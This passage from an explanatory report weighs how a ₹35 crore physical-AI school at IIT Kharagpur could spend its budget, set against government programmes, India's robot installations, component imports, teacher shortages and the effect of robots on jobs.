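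As an endowment paying out 4% a year, the same ₹35 crore would provide ₹1.4 crore annually. That would not cover the eight assistant professors, who cost about ₹1.8 crore a year, but it could pay for one professor and ten doctoral students, with ₹55 lakh left for a technician and equipment. The payments could continue indefinitely if the investments earned enough above 4% to keep up with inflation. The institute could also spend part of the money at the start, for example ₹15 crore on equipment, and invest the other ₹20 crore to yield ₹80 lakh a year.

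At ₹40,000 per square metre, a new building of 5,000 square metres would cost ₹20 crore, more than half the budget. The school would have more money for research if it used existing rooms.

It may not need its own servers either. The government's IndiaAI Mission offers researchers, startups and universities subsidised access to more than 38,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models. The average advertised price has been about ₹65 per chip per hour. At that rate, renting eight chips around the clock would cost ₹46 lakh a year, so the price of one eight-chip server would cover about six years' rental. Only the robots would need some computing on site.

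Technicians are easy to leave out of such a budget, but students can't use a broken robot arm until someone repairs it. Maker Village, a hardware incubator in Kerala, struggled to keep the technical staff who ran its expensive laboratories, according to an interview in *Physical AI* with Alex James, a professor of AI hardware at Digital University Kerala. The incubator brought in private operators and startups to run the facilities for a share of the revenue. Specialist technicians may also be hard to find in Kharagpur, a small town.

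### Google's grant and government money

Google's $5 million for IIT Kharagpur, about ₹46 crore, is larger than the Gupta school's budget but has different aims. Besides research and training, it will pay for AI "frameworks, tools and technological resources" across the campus, according to The Pioneer. IANS's *Google's $5 million support for IIT Kharagpur* (2026) lists students, faculty and educators among those who will receive training. Neither account mentions robotics. The grant could still help the Gupta school indirectly, since the research it funds includes materials science, where AI-run experiments are useful, and agriculture, where a crop model might eventually guide a machine.

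The government's programmes are much larger. The National Mission on Interdisciplinary Cyber-Physical Systems has an outlay of ₹3,660 crore and has set up 25 technology hubs, including AI4ICPS at Kharagpur. That averages about ₹146 crore per hub, or about four times the Gupta school's budget. The average is only a guide to scale, because the hubs might not receive equal shares and also support startups.

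Several hubs specialise in robotics. The best documented is ARTPARK, at the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru, which also receives money from the state of Karnataka. It selects a few teams from hundreds of applicants and supports them for two to four years while they develop a product with its future users. The teams share a computing cluster, prototyping workshops, specialised test rigs and 5G networks for testing connected machines. ARTPARK's chief executive, Raghu Dharmaraju, told *Physical AI* that he looks for technical depth and persistence more than early sales.

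IIT Delhi's hub works on cobots, which are robots designed to share a workspace with people. IIT Hyderabad's hub works on autonomous navigation and has a test track for driverless vehicles and drones. The Gupta school could save a lot of money by testing prototypes at these hubs instead of building its own track or test rigs.

The school could also compete for research grants. The Anusandhan National Research Foundation, a government funding body, offers up to ₹30 crore over three years for a project in AI for science and engineering, or up to ₹50 crore in exceptional cases. A ₹30 crore grant would bring in ₹10 crore a year, more than the school could spend from its own money under the five-year plan. The foundation has a similar programme for drone components, which offers up to ₹50 crore per project. For a young school, the most valuable use of ₹35 crore may therefore be to hire people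 and build prototypes good enough to win larger grants.

A separate ₹100,000-crore government research and development fund offers cheap loans and equity investment. It is meant for companies taking a technology from the laboratory to the market, so a school's graduates are more likely to benefit from it than the school.

All these government figures are approvals, and actual spending can be much lower. Rohit Gupta, of the Principal Scientific Adviser's office, writes in *Physical AI* that "approved outlays are not the same as disbursed funds." The IndiaAI Mission, for example, has an approved outlay of ₹10,372 crore. The government budgeted about ₹552 crore for it for 2024–25, then cut the estimate to ₹173 crore during the year.

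### India's robots

Indian factories installed 9,120 industrial robots in 2024, 7% more than in 2023, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *India Rises to Sixth in Global Factory Robot Installations* (2025). The car industry installed 45% of them, with parts suppliers installing slightly more than carmakers. Makers of plastics and chemicals, the largest customers outside the car industry, installed only 600.

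Growth has since sped up. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published in September 2026, puts India's installations in 2025 at almost 10,500, up 15%. India stayed in sixth place, and its annual installations had more than tripled since 2020. China installed 354,000 robots in 2025, almost 60,000 more than the year before. That increase was larger than the total number of robots operating in India's factories at the end of 2024, which was 52,570.

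In its 2025 release, the International Federation of Robotics warned that India's robot installations might fall in 2026, when a government manufacturing incentive scheme was due to end. A year later, the federation still counted India among the strong growth markets.

Robot density is a fairer way to compare countries of different sizes. Rohit Gupta estimates that India has 5 to 7 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers. The International Federation of Robotics' *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia, and Americas* gives an average of 132 for the world and 267 for Western Europe. South Korea has more than 1,200.

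India's robot density depends heavily on who counts as a manufacturing worker. Tens of millions of Indians make things at home or in small workshops that would never buy a robot. Counting only the about 20 million people employed in registered factories gives about 26 robots per 10,000 workers. That is still only a fifth of the world average, so the way Indian manufacturing is organised explains only part of the gap.

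Low robot density is also weak evidence that India needs physical AI. Many industrial robots repeat fixed motions and would not count as physical AI even under the wide definition. A factory that wants a welding robot needs affordable finance and someone to install it, but usually doesn't need a machine learning researcher. The stronger argument for physical AI is that conventional robots poorly suit many Indian workplaces, where parts arrive in varying positions and the product changes often.

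### Imported parts

India imports many of the parts a robot needs to work, including actuators (the motor units that move its joints), precision gears, magnets, batteries, high-grade sensors and specialised chips. Rohit Gupta warns that India could become a nation of "systems integrators" that assemble imported components while the makers of those components take most of the profit.

Some companies are exceptions. Genrobotics, based in Kerala, makes 90% to 95% of its robots' content in India, according to its profile in *Physical AI*, and Addverb has begun to develop its own sensors. Local production is therefore possible for some robots, though a machine can be mostly Indian by value and still depend on one foreign chip.

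The school could help most with sensors, because advanced sensing is one of its seven fields. Researchers don't need a factory to design a fingertip sensor, build a few dozen and test how dust or heat affects the readings. IIT Madras already has a project on giving robots a sense of touch. The school could also work on simulation software. Sameer Kamat, who heads India's defence research organisation, has urged the country to develop its own design and simulation tools, according to DQINDIA's *India outlines strategic roadmap for self-reliant robotics and physical AI*.

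The money could also pay for training data. Government advisers want a shared national collection for training robots to work in places such as Indian farms and hospitals. Kumar has proposed robot "gymkhanas", or training halls, where people guide robots through tasks by remote control and companies share the recordings. He said Addverb was in advanced talks with two state governments about setting them up.

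If the school ran ten arms for five hours a day on 200 days a year, it would record 10,000 hours a year. At that rate, it would need 50 years to match the 500,000 hours that Generalist had by April 2026. But a few thousand hours of recordings of one neglected task, such as sorting instruments in a crowded hospital, could be useful to everyone because nobody else has them.

The school can do much less about actuators and gears. The Kharagpur campus has the engineers to design a better gearbox and the machines to make a prototype, but a low price comes from producing hundreds of thousands, which Chinese suppliers already do. Government advisers have proposed paying incentives to Indian component makers, which would address the cost directly. The school can do even less about chips. The Tata group's semiconductor factory at Dholera, in Gujarat, has a planned cost of ₹91,000 crore, 2,600 times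 the school's budget.

A school also cannot make robots affordable for small manufacturers, but it could show them which jobs are worth automating. A workshop owner might learn from a two-week trial that a ₹37-lakh arm would stand idle most of the day.

### Teachers and graduates

The AI department already seems short of teachers. The government's norm for IITs is one teacher for every ten students. With 30 undergraduates in each of four years and more than 40 doctoral students, the department would need about 16 teachers, not counting those needed for its master's students. It listed eight in mid-2026. Teachers from other departments probably help, but new programmes for doctors, engineers and working professionals would add to the teaching load.

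Hiring has been difficult across the IITs. In 2021 the education ministry told parliament that they had several thousand vacant teaching posts, with the most at Kharagpur, which had about 800. These figures are five years old and cover every subject, so they don't show the size of the AI shortage. AI is probably one of the harder subjects to hire for, since companies often pay a new PhD far more than the ₹23 lakh an assistant professor costs. A donor's money could help by topping up salaries or giving new staff a laboratory from their first day.

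There is less evidence on demand for graduates. In Deccan Chronicle's *Physical AI can Help India Move Beyond its Traditional Tech-Services Role*, Pervinder Johar, chief executive of the industrial AI company Avathon, argues that India has strong people in the separate disciplines but needs AI researchers to work closely with roboticists, chip designers and people who know a particular industry. This supports the Gupta school's plan to mix disciplines, but Johar's company sells physical AI, and he gave no figures for vacancies or salaries.

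Robot sales give a rough estimate of part of the demand for engineers. If an engineer can install and program ten robots a year, 10,500 new robots provide work for about 1,000 engineers. A few universities could supply that many. Demand could be much larger if the markets for drones, medical devices and warehouse robots grow quickly, but a school that opens in 2027 would train its first undergraduates for the jobs of 2031, which are hard to predict.

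The government's skills programmes mostly offer more basic training to larger numbers of people. The IndiaAI Mission aims to reach more than five million students. IIT Bombay's e-Yantra project gives university students practice in building robots. The heavy industries ministry's four smart-manufacturing centres have received more than 20,000 visitors from industry, and one of them has trained over 500 "digital champions" to use connected machines and data. A visit can persuade a factory manager to consider a robot, but the factory then needs someone who can make it work. The Gupta school could train such people, particularly if it taught engineers already employed in the region's steelworks and mines.

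### Robots and jobs

The government's Economic Survey for 2023–24 estimated that India must create nearly eight million jobs a year outside farming until 2030. Robots that replace workers could make this harder, whereas ageing countries such as Japan need robots partly because they have too few workers.

Sewer cleaning is the most persuasive case for robots in India, because the work kills people and the law forbids employers from sending workers into sewers without protection. Vimal Govind and his college classmates were developing powered suits for heavy lifting when a fatal manhole accident nearby changed their plans. They founded Genrobotics and built Bandicoot, a partly autonomous robot that goes down a manhole in place of a person. The company trains sanitation workers to operate it, so they keep an income without having to enter a space full of toxic gas.

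Genrobotics has about 300 robotic systems in 19 states and three union territories. Even if all of them were sewer robots with four operators each, they would provide only about 1,200 jobs. A government scheme has registered more than 80,000 sewer and septic-tank workers, so retraining has reached at most a small share of them. The company's profile omits the operators' pay and what happened to workers it did not retrain.

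The example may not apply to other industries. A city buys a sewer robot mainly to prevent deaths, and can require that the workers it replaces be the ones to operate it. A warehouse owner usually buys robots to cut costs, and retraining every worker as an operator would defeat that purpose. Kumar accepts that robots will eliminate some jobs but expects them to create others, and says Indian construction companies are short of workers. As a robot maker, he has an interest in the optimistic view, but the labour shortage is a good reason to expect less harm in construction than elsewhere.

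Ajay Kumar Sood, the Principal Scientific Adviser, wants India's robots to augment people instead of replacing them, DQINDIA reported. The same machine can do either, depending on how the buyer uses it. A robotic arm that hands instruments to a nurse might let her see more patients or let the hospital employ fewer nurses. A school can influence this a little through its choice of projects, for example by first building robots for jobs that injure people or that employers can't fill.

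### The case for moving early

At the TiEcon Delhi-NCR conference for entrepreneurs in December 2026, S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the IT ministry, argued that India has "a distinct advantage" in physical AI and should act before others establish their lead. IANS reported that he wants Indian companies to turn data into their own products instead of contributing to innovations led from abroad.

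This argument is partly convincing. India has many software engineers, relatively low costs and a wide range of problems on which to test robots. It is also right to worry about data, because if Indian workers record demonstrations for foreign companies, those companies will own the resulting models and the data will be hard to recover. But an early start would not by itself make up for missing components. The United States already leads in robot models and China in parts and production, so India would be early only in areas they have neglected, such as sewer robots.

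A report released at the same conference raised doubts about whether Indian companies can grow. It surveyed startups working on advanced technologies in general and found that 95% had tested their technology in the field or sold it commercially, but 87% had no funding or were at the earliest funding stages. If both percentages cover the same companies, at least 82% had tested or sold their technology but had little or no investment. "Field-tested" can mean a single trial, so some investors may have had good reason to wait.

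The startups also complained of high research costs, slow testing and certification, and government pilots that did not lead to larger orders. Founders in *Physical AI* describe similar problems. EyeROV, which makes underwater robots in Kochi, says hardware companies take seven to ten years to mature and government customers usually pay only after delivery. At Maker Village, typical seed funding is ₹10 lakh to ₹20 lakh, less than the price of one UR5e.

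The Gupta school could help with testing. The government plans accredited laboratories for robots, and a university with a hospital, workshops and independent staff would be a reasonable place for one. Accreditation would take time and money, but startups could pay for tests, which would give the school an income after its first five years. The school can help less with investment. If it spent its ₹35 crore over five years, the money would run out at least two years before a robot company founded by a student in the first year could be expected to mature, judging by EyeROV.
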